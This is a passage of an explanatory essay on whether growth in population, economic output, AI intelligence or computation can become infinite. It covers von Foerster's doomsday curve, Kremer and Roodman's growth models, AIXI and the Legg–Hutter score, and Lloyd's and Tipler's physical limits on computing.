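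Population could not have followed the last stretch of the curve in any case. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before t₀, so from May 2025 onwards every doubling would have had to be shorter than a pregnancy. About eleven hours before t₀, the formula gives one person for every square metre of land. Human reproduction has a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out the singularity. But population left the curve long before biology or a shortage of space could have forced it to.

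### When growth left the curve

The total fell below the formula's figure in about 1993, but the growth rate had dropped below the formula's rate in the mid-1970s. Between 1970 and 1975, population grew by 1.96% a year, slightly faster than the 1.86% that the formula gives. Between 1975 and 1980, it grew by 1.79% a year, while the formula gives 2.05%. The total took almost two more decades to fall below the formula's figure because it had been above it when growth slowed.

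Worldometer's *World Population* puts the highest growth rate at 2.09%, in the late 1960s. Cohen places the peak a few years earlier. Either way, growth began to slow within about a decade of the paper's publication. Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

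The proposed mechanism fails more clearly than the forecast. Under the formula, larger populations grow faster, at about 2.1% a year with 4 billion people and about 4.3% with 8 billion. Actual growth was close to the first figure in the 1970s, but in 2025, with more than 8 billion people, it was only about 0.85%.

Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Births per woman fell from about 5.1 in 1965 to 4.1 in 1975 and 2.75 in 2000 (UN series in *World Population (2024 and historical)*), and the UN now puts the figure at 2.25. Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*, links the decline to higher incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. Population is still growing, partly because large generations born earlier are now having children. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (*WPP2024 Key Messages*, 2024). World population doubled from 3 to 6 billion between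 1959 and 1999, but on this projection it will never reach 12 billion.

Von Foerster and colleagues were confident that technology would provide enough food, as it had for a hundred generations. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". To prevent this, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes, though no single mechanism of this kind controlled it.

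The proposal would make little sense if the authors thought the date was unavoidable. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the paper was meant partly to show how hopeless it is to assume that a complex system will keep behaving as it has. On this reading, the failure of the forecast supports the paper's larger point. But the authors also defended their mathematics and conclusions when critics attacked both in *Science*, so readers had some reason to take the equation at face value.

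### Kremer's loop of people and ideas

The 1960 paper does not explain in detail how cooperation produces more people. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer built a two-part model in which technology provides the link.

1. Technology limits population. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional person adds less output than the one before. Population rises until income per person has fallen to subsistence, the level at which people just replace themselves. Better technology raises income for a while, and population then grows until income is back at subsistence.
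2. Population drives technology. Everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, and once one person has it, everyone can use it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the rate.

To see how this leads to a hyperbola, let *A* stand for technology and *p* for population, and let output be Ap^α, with α below 1 because land is scarce. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1). Setting this equal to subsistence income *y* gives

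p = (A/y)^(1/(1−α)).

With α = 1/2, for example, population rises with the square of *A*, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 2% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. By the second part of the model, the growth rate of technology is some constant *g* times *p*, and so

dp/dt = gp² / (1 − α).

The exponent on *p* is 2, which corresponds to *k* = 1 in von Foerster's formula, close to his fitted value of 0.990.

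Kremer also tested the model on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. As the model predicts, the regions that started with more people later grew faster in technology and population. This supports the loop itself, because the comparison does not depend on fitting a curve to world totals. But there were only a few such regions, and they differed in many ways besides population.

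According to a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a post about a later growth model, Kremer's idea fits estimates going back a million years but stopped working perhaps two centuries ago. Above a certain income, people no longer turn economic progress into more children, and Kremer adjusted the model to allow for this. The commenter calls the breakdown the natural fate of models of early growth. That is fair to Kremer, who did not use the simple model to forecast infinity. But a forecaster who relies on such a model needs to know when its early phase will end, and the fitted curve does not show this. In an older example from Birchenall, an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic growth would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

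### Roodman's model of world output

Output per person kept rising when population growth slowed, so economic output is perhaps a better measure of the loop. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE onwards. A simple exponential fits this history badly because growth has sped up so much. Roodman's model allows for random shocks, so it gives probabilities for a range of futures. Under the model, an explosion in output is almost certain, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, adds in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

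Roodman calls infinite output implausible in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the technical paper behind the post, but says that this alone does not invalidate the approach. Like Solomonoff, he takes an infinite result as a sign that the equations leave something out. If the model also tracks natural resources and lets economic activity change how much of them is left, the infinities disappear, and output can explode and then collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends toward instability in the long run and that the range of believable futures is wide.

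The forecast has another weakness, which von Foerster's shares. Davidson points out that when ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, growth can keep accelerating only if more output leads to more people. It did for most of the history that Roodman fitted, but in the economy he projects forward, richer people tend to have fewer children. Economists who use such models are therefore not surprised that growth has not accelerated since 1880.

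### Copying AI labour

AI might restore the link between output and labour. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes labour as "accumulable" for most of the past 10,000 years, meaning that higher output led to more labour. This stopped when families began to have fewer children as they got richer. But a company that earns more can buy more chips and run more copies of an AI system. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) similarly argues that AI could turn money into researchers, as economic growth once did by increasing the population.

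The 1960 curve failed because extra income stopped producing extra people. That need not happen with software, so the curve's failure does not prove that AI cannot accelerate growth. If AI systems can do all the work that people do, Kremer's loop could start again with copies of those systems in place of children. It could also run much faster, since a child needs about twenty years to become a researcher.

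The loop would still need inputs that may not keep growing as its output grows, and Thorstad's worries about bottlenecks and ideas getting harder to find apply to AI copies as much as to people. Growth can also slow by choice. Population growth slowed after 1970 because people who could have had larger families chose not to, not because food or land ran out. Companies or governments could likewise decide to stop adding AI systems while they still had the means to add more.

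The main evidence for the curve also does not apply to this reply. The two thousand years of data describe people who turned better living conditions into more children, and AI systems have no comparable history. If copies can replace people, acceleration could resume, but that does not establish a date or a final level. To estimate either, a forecaster would need to know how much research each additional copy adds and how quickly companies can build the hardware to run it.

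## AIXI, a most intelligent agent with a finite score

A curve that shows the number of people or computer operations heading for infinity has a clear meaning, because both can be counted. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so asking whether it could become infinite first requires a way to measure it, and the best-known mathematical measure has a finite maximum.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Hutter and another AI researcher, Shane Legg, proposed this measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They first defined intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it acts on. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well it is doing.

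One example is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the money won is the reward. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins were biased, an intelligent player would eventually notice and change the guess.

The *Legg–Hutter score* combines an agent's results in all computable environments, meaning those whose rules a computer program can describe:

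Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent. The formula takes account only of which actions it chooses after each possible history.
- μ is one environment, including the rule that determines rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
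- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the *reference machine*.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score.

An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

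The score cannot be infinite. No environment gives a total reward above 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that one environment always gives the full reward and another never gives any, whatever the agent does. Every score therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1.

A high score requires doing well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess, which is just one environment. A simple program that records which actions have led to rewards would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that it could use. Looking ahead raises the score further. In one test environment, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the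 way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom.

### How AIXI chooses

AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. It does not know at first which environment it is in, so it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and proceeds as follows.

1. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler hypotheses are more probable.
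2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers the probability of the others, according to Bayes' rule.
3. For each action it could take next, it works out every possible future under every hypothesis, assuming that it will also choose well later on.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward and returns to step 2.

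Suppose, for example, that AIXI has one move remaining and only two hypotheses to consider. Hypothesis A's program is three bits shorter than hypothesis B's, and both have predicted the past equally well, so A is eight times as probable. Going left earns a reward of 0.5 if A is true and nothing if B is true. Going right earns 0.3 if A is true and 1 if B is true. The expected reward is 0.44 for left and 0.38 for right, so AIXI goes left.

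Now suppose AIXI makes one more observation before moving, one that is certain under B but only 25% likely under A. A is then only twice as probable as B. The expected reward falls to 0.33 for left and rises to 0.53 for right, so AIXI goes right.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI explores when it expects what it learns to increase its later rewards, and it stops once it is certain enough. Even the most intelligent possible agent, in this sense, is therefore not omniscient. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions, but generally not of actions it never takes.

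The highest score does not guarantee success either. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets the note for answering yes and nothing for answering no. After 12 rounds, an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but in round 13 the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. AIXI does best on average over all environments, but it can still do badly in some of them.

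### A maximum that no machine reaches

AIXI has the highest Legg–Hutter score because the score is defined as the quantity AIXI maximises in step 4, expected reward averaged over all environments with the weights 2^(−K(μ)). *Universal Intelligence* derives the score from earlier work on AIXI. AIXI's first place therefore shows only that intelligence has a ceiling if it means average success of this kind, and is not independent evidence that intelligence has a ceiling.

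No computer program can match AIXI exactly. To compute the weights, it would have to find the shortest program for every environment, and no general method can do this. Even with the right weights, the calculation in step 3 would be far too large to carry out.

Programs can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter prove this for a version of the score in which later rewards count for less. A program could store AIXI's first thousand moves in a table, play them, and then do anything. It would lose only what it might have earned after move 1,000, and a longer table would reduce that loss. A correct table exists for every length, but no single program can compute them all.

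Computable agents could therefore keep improving forever without reaching the maximum score, just as the sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... keeps rising without reaching 1. Genewein and colleagues write that brute-force approximations of AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

### Tic-tac-toe, chess and a change of scale

Hutter explains the idea of a ceiling with board games. Suppose a world consists only of tic-tac-toe games. A perfect strategy exists, and programs can easily learn it by playing against themselves. Once they have, faster computers cannot improve their play, so a speed explosion would not lead to an intelligence explosion in that world.

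Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game. This takes far too much computing for any practical machine, so chess programs can keep getting better without becoming perfect. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

The formula 1/(1 − *I*) makes progress towards perfect chess look infinite. It has a simple meaning if a program's score *I* is the fraction of its moves that are perfect.

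| Score *I* | Frequency of mistakes | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | one move in 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | one move in 100 | 100 |
| 0.999 | one move in 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last column gives the average number of moves per mistake. If *I* reached 1 on a certain date, a chart of the last column would show a finite-time singularity, while a chart of the first column would show the same program learning to play perfectly.

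Mean time between failures, Ord's example of a harmless infinity, works in the same way. He explains it with a distinction from physics. A *coordinate singularity* is an infinity that disappears when one measures the same thing differently, while an *essential singularity* remains. The first equations for a black hole gave an infinity at its edge as well as at its centre. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity at the edge came only from their choice of coordinates.

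Only some changes of scale can remove an infinity. Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, but the fraction of perfect moves and the number of moves per mistake are not, because the fraction can never exceed 1 while the number of moves per mistake can grow without limit.

The same problem affects METR's *time horizon*, a widely used measure of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord considers it somewhat like a mean time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's test, however long the task, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might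 solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The current test could not detect an infinite horizon, since its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours.

Efficiency has this weakness too. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other problems.

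### Faster or more intelligent

Solomonoff's series leads to infinite speed, and Hutter uses a thought experiment to ask whether anyone would experience this as infinite intelligence. He imagines a virtual world of software minds running on computers that keep getting faster. He calls these minds *insiders* and the ordinary humans who watch them *outsiders*. What each group notices depends on how the virtual world uses its extra computing power.

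If the whole virtual world speeds up evenly, the insiders notice no change within it, but if they can look out at the real world, they see it slow down. With Solomonoff's kind of acceleration, an endless future for the insiders would fit into a finite time outside, and the outside world would seem to them to stop.

Outsiders could record events in the virtual world and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who cannot decode it. Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has really happened if neither group experiences one. Outsiders could still notice its physical effects. He expects that humans would lose the competition for resources if the insiders turned more and more matter into computers.

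The extra computing power could instead support more insiders. No individual would become more intelligent, but the society as a whole might, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. However, Hutter sees no clear connection between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

A third possibility is to speed up the minds but not their surroundings. The insiders would then have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions. But Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from limited information.

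The Legg–Hutter score separates speed from intelligence more strictly. Two programs that always choose the same actions have the same score, even if one runs a million times faster. Extra speed raises the score only if the program uses it to choose better actions, and there is a limit to how much better its actions can get. Hutter describes AIXI as an algorithm that would make optimal decisions with infinite computing power. So even if Solomonoff's series could run to its end, the resulting machine could score no higher than AIXI, whose score is below 1.

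### The choice of reference machine

An environment's complexity depends on the reference machine, since a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. The difference is limited because any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program. This limit makes the choice of machine unimportant for many mathematical purposes, but Leike and Hutter show that the choice still matters for AIXI.

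On some reference machines, a very short program encodes the strange hypothesis that an agent will never receive reward again if it departs from a certain fixed policy. Suppose AIXI starts out 91% sure of this hypothesis. As long as AIXI follows the policy, the hypothesis makes the same predictions as its main rival, so nothing AIXI observes counts against it. Departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most 0.09, even if AIXI would get the full reward of 1 were the hypothesis false. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than about 0.1.

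The policy may be poor. If it correctly predicts only every third digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, AIXI does no better, and tossing a coin would give better predictions. In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that such an AIXI can score close to the minimum when measured with an ordinary reference machine. They also show that for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives a score close to the maximum.

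Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a short translation program to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because we would still have to choose the standard machine.

Another remedy is to make AIXI explore more so that it tests the threat. One such agent eventually performs well on average with any reference machine, but it has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

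This criticism undermines the claim that AIXI is *the* most intelligent agent, because the choice of reference machine affects which agent gets the highest score. But the score still has a ceiling, since its maximum is below 1 on every reference machine.

### Whether one number is enough

Other critics object to the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. A machine that improved enormously, but only in very complex environments, would hardly raise its score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining intelligence this way.

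Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, accept that one may question whether average performance over all computable worlds matters for machines in our world. They reply that leaving out some worlds would require strong assumptions about which to keep.

Some choice of weights is necessary because, as Leike and Hutter prove, any agent that does better than another in some computable environment does worse in a different one. They find a point at which the two agents would act differently and construct an environment that rewards only the second agent's choice. So even compared with an agent that always repeats the same action, AIXI does better only on average, and that average depends on the weights.

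Researchers also disagree about what the number should measure. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that intelligence is the ability to learn many skills efficiently, so a measure of it should compare a system's skills with the data and computing power it needed to acquire them. These disagreements do not support the idea of infinite intelligence, because someone who thinks that no single number can represent intelligence would have to specify which ability becomes infinite.

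### An agent that cannot model itself

AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It reasons as if it were outside the world, exchanging signals with it, and it cannot represent another AIXI in its environment. Because it gives worlds containing AIXI a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can lead it to believe that it is in one.

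This is a serious gap in a theory of self-improving machines, because a machine that plans to improve itself has to reason about itself as part of the world. The gap also affects Hutter's proposed society of agents that approximate AIXI, in which each agent's surroundings consist largely of the other agents.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a solution. Its agents are part of the world they predict and can predict one another consistently. The framework builds on *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The paper also proves that there is a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can use it.

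These agents have what the work calls "infinite-order theory of mind". Each can predict what the other predicts that it will predict, and so on without end. The number of levels of prediction is infinite, but this doesn't mean that the agents have infinite intelligence. The proof shows that a society of ideal agents is a consistent idea but doesn't provide a practical way to build one.

### Small differences near the maximum

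Even if the score has a ceiling, a tiny gain just below it might have enormous effects. Hutter suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage in score could decide which agents survive or hold power. He compares this to sports where a split second determines the winner, though he admits the analogy is weak.

The chess scores show how this could happen. Suppose a task takes 1,000 moves and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, a program with a score of 0.99 completes the task about once in 23,000 attempts, while a program with a score of 0.999 completes it more than a third of the time. The scores differ by less than 0.01, but the second program is thousands of times more likely to succeed. In tasks that tolerate some mistakes, the same difference might hardly matter.

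The existence of a ceiling also does not show how far below it humans are. Hutter thinks there is probably a lot of room above us. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more than worms, and he knows of no good reason why the series should end with us. But he cannot rule out that people are already close to the best possible at achieving their goals. If they are, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people, but people could still understand them.

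### Designing a more intelligent machine

Good's argument requires machines that can design machines more intelligent than themselves. Samuel Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, argues that this is impossible under certain conditions. (He did not write *1960*.) He measures intelligence by what an agent knows, whereas the Legg–Hutter score is based on what it does. His agents receive no rewards or observations and list mathematical facts forever.

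Alexander measures their intelligence with *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of 0, 1, 2, ... and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Computer programs can stand for ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints other programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. So a program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2, ..., stands for ω.

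Alexander conjectures that it takes more and more intelligence to find ways of reaching larger ordinals. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal above all those whose programs the agent knows to be valid.

An agent can reach an infinite level of intelligence on this scale just by knowing that the program for ω is valid, which a reader who followed the explanation above also knows. The scale also allows intelligence to increase forever without reaching a given level. An agent at level ω could design machines at levels 1, 2, 3, and so on forever, each more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the agent.

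The argument against designing a more intelligent machine has four steps.

1. Machine A designs machine B. A knows B's code and knows that B never accepts a false mathematical statement.
2. A uses the code to write a new program that prints every ordinal program B knows to be valid.
3. Since B is never wrong about this, A knows that all the printed programs are valid, and so the new program is valid as well.
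4. The new program stands for an ordinal larger than any that B knows. A knows a larger ordinal than B does, so A has the higher level of intelligence.

If every machine knew the code and truthfulness of the next, each would therefore be less intelligent than its designer. The series would have to end, because nobody can count down through the ordinals forever. The first step down from ω leads to some finite number, such as a million, after which at most a million steps remain. Alexander points out that this result holds even for readers who reject his measure of intelligence, since the result is only that no such series of machines can be infinite.

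Alexander's proof is valid for his idealised agents, which have unlimited time and know every logical consequence of what they know. These assumptions limit what it implies about real machines. A programmer can write a chess program that beats her, even though with unlimited time she could work through its code by hand and find every move it would make. Alexander's measure includes everything she could eventually learn this way, but an intelligence explosion depends on what machines can do in a limited time.

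The theorem also applies only if the designer knows that its creation never believes anything false in mathematics. Developers of today's AI systems have the complete code but cannot show this, and the systems do make mathematical errors. The theorem does not rule out a designer who lacks this knowledge producing something more intelligent than itself.

Alexander considers the objection that a machine can learn new things after its designer has finished it. He answers that it will have made only finitely many observations by any given time, and that someone could tell the designer what they were. But he accepts that collaboration can get around the theorem. If two machines each write part of a third and keep their parts secret from each other, neither knows the whole code, and the third may be more intelligent than both. Large software projects already come close to this condition without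 secrecy, since usually no single contributor knows all the code. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion".

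## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer and Tipler's infinite one

AIXI has unlimited computing power by definition, but a real machine has only as much as its matter and energy allow. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, roughly the size of a laptop. He used only the known laws of physics. If those laws are right, his limits hold for any design, including any that a superintelligence might invent.

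### Energy limits speed

A computer performs an operation by changing from one state to another, for example by turning a 0 into a 1. The change counts as an operation only if a measurement could reliably tell the two states apart. Physicists call such states *orthogonal*. In *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, Margolus and Levitin proved that a system needs a minimum time to get from one orthogonal state to another, and that this time depends on the system's energy.

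A quantum system can combine many energy levels at once. Let p_n be the share of the level with energy E_n, counted from the lowest level, and let *E* be the average energy. Two sums describe how much the state at time *t* still overlaps with the state at the start:

C = Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and D = Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ).

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The states are orthogonal when *C* and *D* are both zero. The proof uses the fact that cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) for every *x* of zero or more. Putting x = E_n t/ħ and averaging over the levels gives

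C ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + D).

When *C* and *D* are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), so *t* is at least πħ/(2E). A system with average energy *E* can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second.

An older limit used the spread of the energies instead of their average. A system with a fixed average can have an arbitrarily large spread, so the older limit allowed arbitrarily fast computing on a fixed supply of energy. Margolus and Levitin proved a limit that rules this out.

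Lloyd pointed out that dividing the energy among more logic gates doesn't change the total speed, because two gates with half the energy each run at half the speed. A kilogram of matter can contribute at most the energy equivalent of its whole mass, which is about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc². Putting this into 2E/(πħ) gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Long calculations may run at half that speed, because a system can move through a long series of different states only half as fast as it can switch back and forth between two. This doesn't overturn the bound, which *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) treats as fundamental. The paper also identifies the systems that reach it exactly.

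### Memory, delay and heat

Memory depends on how many different states a system can be in. Ten coins can show 1,024 combinations of heads and tails, so they can store 10 bits. Entropy, a quantity from thermodynamics, measures the same number of states on a different scale, so the maximum entropy of a kilogram of matter in a litre gives its maximum memory. Lloyd imagined all the matter turned into radiation at about 590 million degrees and estimated a memory of 2 × 10³¹ bits, which he said would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Undiscovered particles would change the figure little, because ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would give only ten times the memory.

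The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a more general limit. Under the *Bekenstein bound*, a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light. For Lloyd's computer the bound is about 10⁴² bits, far more than radiation can store, and only a black hole reaches the bound. But it rules out infinite memory in any region of finite size and energy, whatever the region contains.

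Light takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's one-litre computer, and no signal can travel faster. In that time, each bit flips about ten billion times, so the parts of the machine have to do most of their work without information from the rest. Compressing the machine shortens the delay. If it were compressed into a one-kilogram black hole, a signal could cross it in about the time one operation takes. The maximum number of operations per second would stay the same, but memory would fall to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and Lloyd did not claim to know whether a black hole can compute at all. Larger machines have longer delays, and a message would take about 100,000 years to cross a computer the size of our galaxy.

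Heat makes these limits harder to approach. By *Landauer's principle*, erasing a bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. An operation that can run backwards, such as swapping 0 and 1, need not release any heat, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any calculation can consist entirely of such operations. But real computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing information. Lloyd calculated that his computer would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the power of the Sun. A working machine would have to run well below the maximum speed.

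### 109 doublings

The largest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Lloyd's limit is 5.4 × 10³² times as high, so speed would have to double roughly 109 times to reach it. Each arithmetic operation on a supercomputer consists of many elementary ones, which lowers the number of doublings, but a supercomputer also weighs far more than a kilogram, which raises it. Neither correction changes the number by more than a couple of dozen.

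Lloyd also described a computer made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations a second, the machine would perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second without having to resemble an explosion. The table compares the two computers with two much larger ones, whose figures come from simply multiplying Lloyd's formula by the mass.

| Computer | Operations per second | Doublings above 10¹⁸ |
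|---|---|---|
| One kilogram of ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ | 73 |
| One kilogram, all mass used as energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 109 |
| The mass of the Sun, used the same way | 1.1 × 10⁸¹ | 209 |
| 200 billion stars like the Sun | 2.2 × 10⁹² | 247 |

Going from one star to 200 billion adds only 38 doublings. At the pace of Moore's law, one doubling every two years, the 109 doublings to Lloyd's limit would take 218 years. Lloyd gave a similar figure, 250 years, for the laptops of his time, and thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long. With the one-month minimum doubling time from the earlier version of Solomonoff's series, the 109 doublings would take less than 13 years. A limit far above today's machines can therefore still stop exponential growth within a human lifetime.

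The formula gives a finite speed for any finite amount of energy. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the whole universe and calculated that it can have performed only a finite number of operations since it began. A computer would need unlimited energy or unlimited time to exceed every finite total. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed a way to get unlimited energy, and Freeman Dyson proposed a way to use unlimited time.

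### Tipler's Omega Point

Tipler supposes that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse. Gravity would then compress everything, within a finite time, into a final singularity, a state of infinite density. According to a summary by the physicist David Deutsch, quoted in the book *The Beginning and the End* (2013), such a universe would have finite space and time but unlimited memory, usable energy and number of possible computing steps.

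The infinity arises in much the same way as in Solomonoff's series. As the universe shrinks, it gets hotter and denser without limit, and more energy allows faster computing. Suppose a computer's speed doubles every time the remaining time halves. If it performs a million operations while the time left falls from two seconds to one, it performs another million in the next half-second and another million in the quarter-second after that. The total is infinite, so to a mind running on the computer, the last second would seem endless.

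The parts of the universe must also stay in contact, or no single computer could use all of it. An *event horizon* is a boundary that no signal from the other side can ever cross. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, argues that without event horizons the Bekenstein bound would let stored information grow to infinity as the end approached. In the mathematics he uses, a final singularity without event horizons is a single point, which he calls the *Omega Point*. A collapsing universe would be infinitely unlikely to reach such an end by itself, so he proposes that life, by which he means intelligent computers, would steer the collapse so that no horizon remained. In *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizons, Holography*, he accepts that this would take infinitely many interventions.

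Tipler gives the theory a religious meaning and describes the Omega Point as omniscient. But even on his assumptions, nothing in the universe is omniscient before the end. As in any finite-time singularity, the computer's operations and stored information become infinite only at the final point, at which no mind could think or act. Tipler also writes that the complexity of the system to be controlled grows to infinity, so there might always be things the computer did not know. And some questions cannot be answered, for reasons of logic, however much computing is available.

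### Objections to the Omega Point

Tipler bases his case for life's role on a conflict between two laws. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe's total entropy cannot fall. But if event horizons exist, the Bekenstein bound limits that entropy to an amount that shrinks with the square of the universe's radius. Near the end of a collapse, the limit would drop below the entropy the universe already contains. Tipler concludes that there can be no horizons, and that life must therefore be present to remove them.

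The physicists Ellis and Coule concluded instead from the same bound that infinite computing is impossible, because the amount of information the universe can hold shrinks to zero as its radius does. Tipler answered in *Genesis* that the bound cannot apply in this form, because the second law of thermodynamics would then fail at energies far below those at which known physics becomes unreliable. This reply has some force if the universe collapses. If it never collapses, entropy is not forced into a shrinking space, and the bound and the second law can both hold without any help from life.

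Tipler argues separately that the universe must be closed, meaning that space is finite but has no edge. Black holes appear to destroy information, which quantum mechanics does not allow. If there were no event horizons, the information could eventually escape, and a universe without event horizons has to be closed. But Lloyd describes work in string theory which suggests that a black hole releases the information, in altered form, in the radiation it emits as it evaporates. If so, the puzzle can be solved without a closed universe.

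Another weakness is how far the theory extends known physics. Lloyd notes that gravity and quantum effects both matter at extreme densities, and that nobody yet has a theory combining them. Tipler's computer would have to pass through those conditions and then perform infinitely many more operations.

### Accelerating expansion and changing dark energy

In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which *The Beginning and the End* treats as a serious setback for the theory. Physicists attribute the acceleration to *dark energy*, whose nature they do not know. If dark energy keeps its present strength, the universe will never collapse. It will also have event horizons, because light from sufficiently distant galaxies will never reach us. Constant dark energy would therefore rule out the Omega Point, which requires both a collapse and the absence of event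 horizons.

Dark energy might change, however. Tipler, Graber and colleagues showed in *Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons* that quintessence, a changing field, could produce an Omega Point if it behaved in a particular way near the end of the universe. In 2025, the DESI project, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening, but the evidence fell short of what physicists normally require for a discovery.

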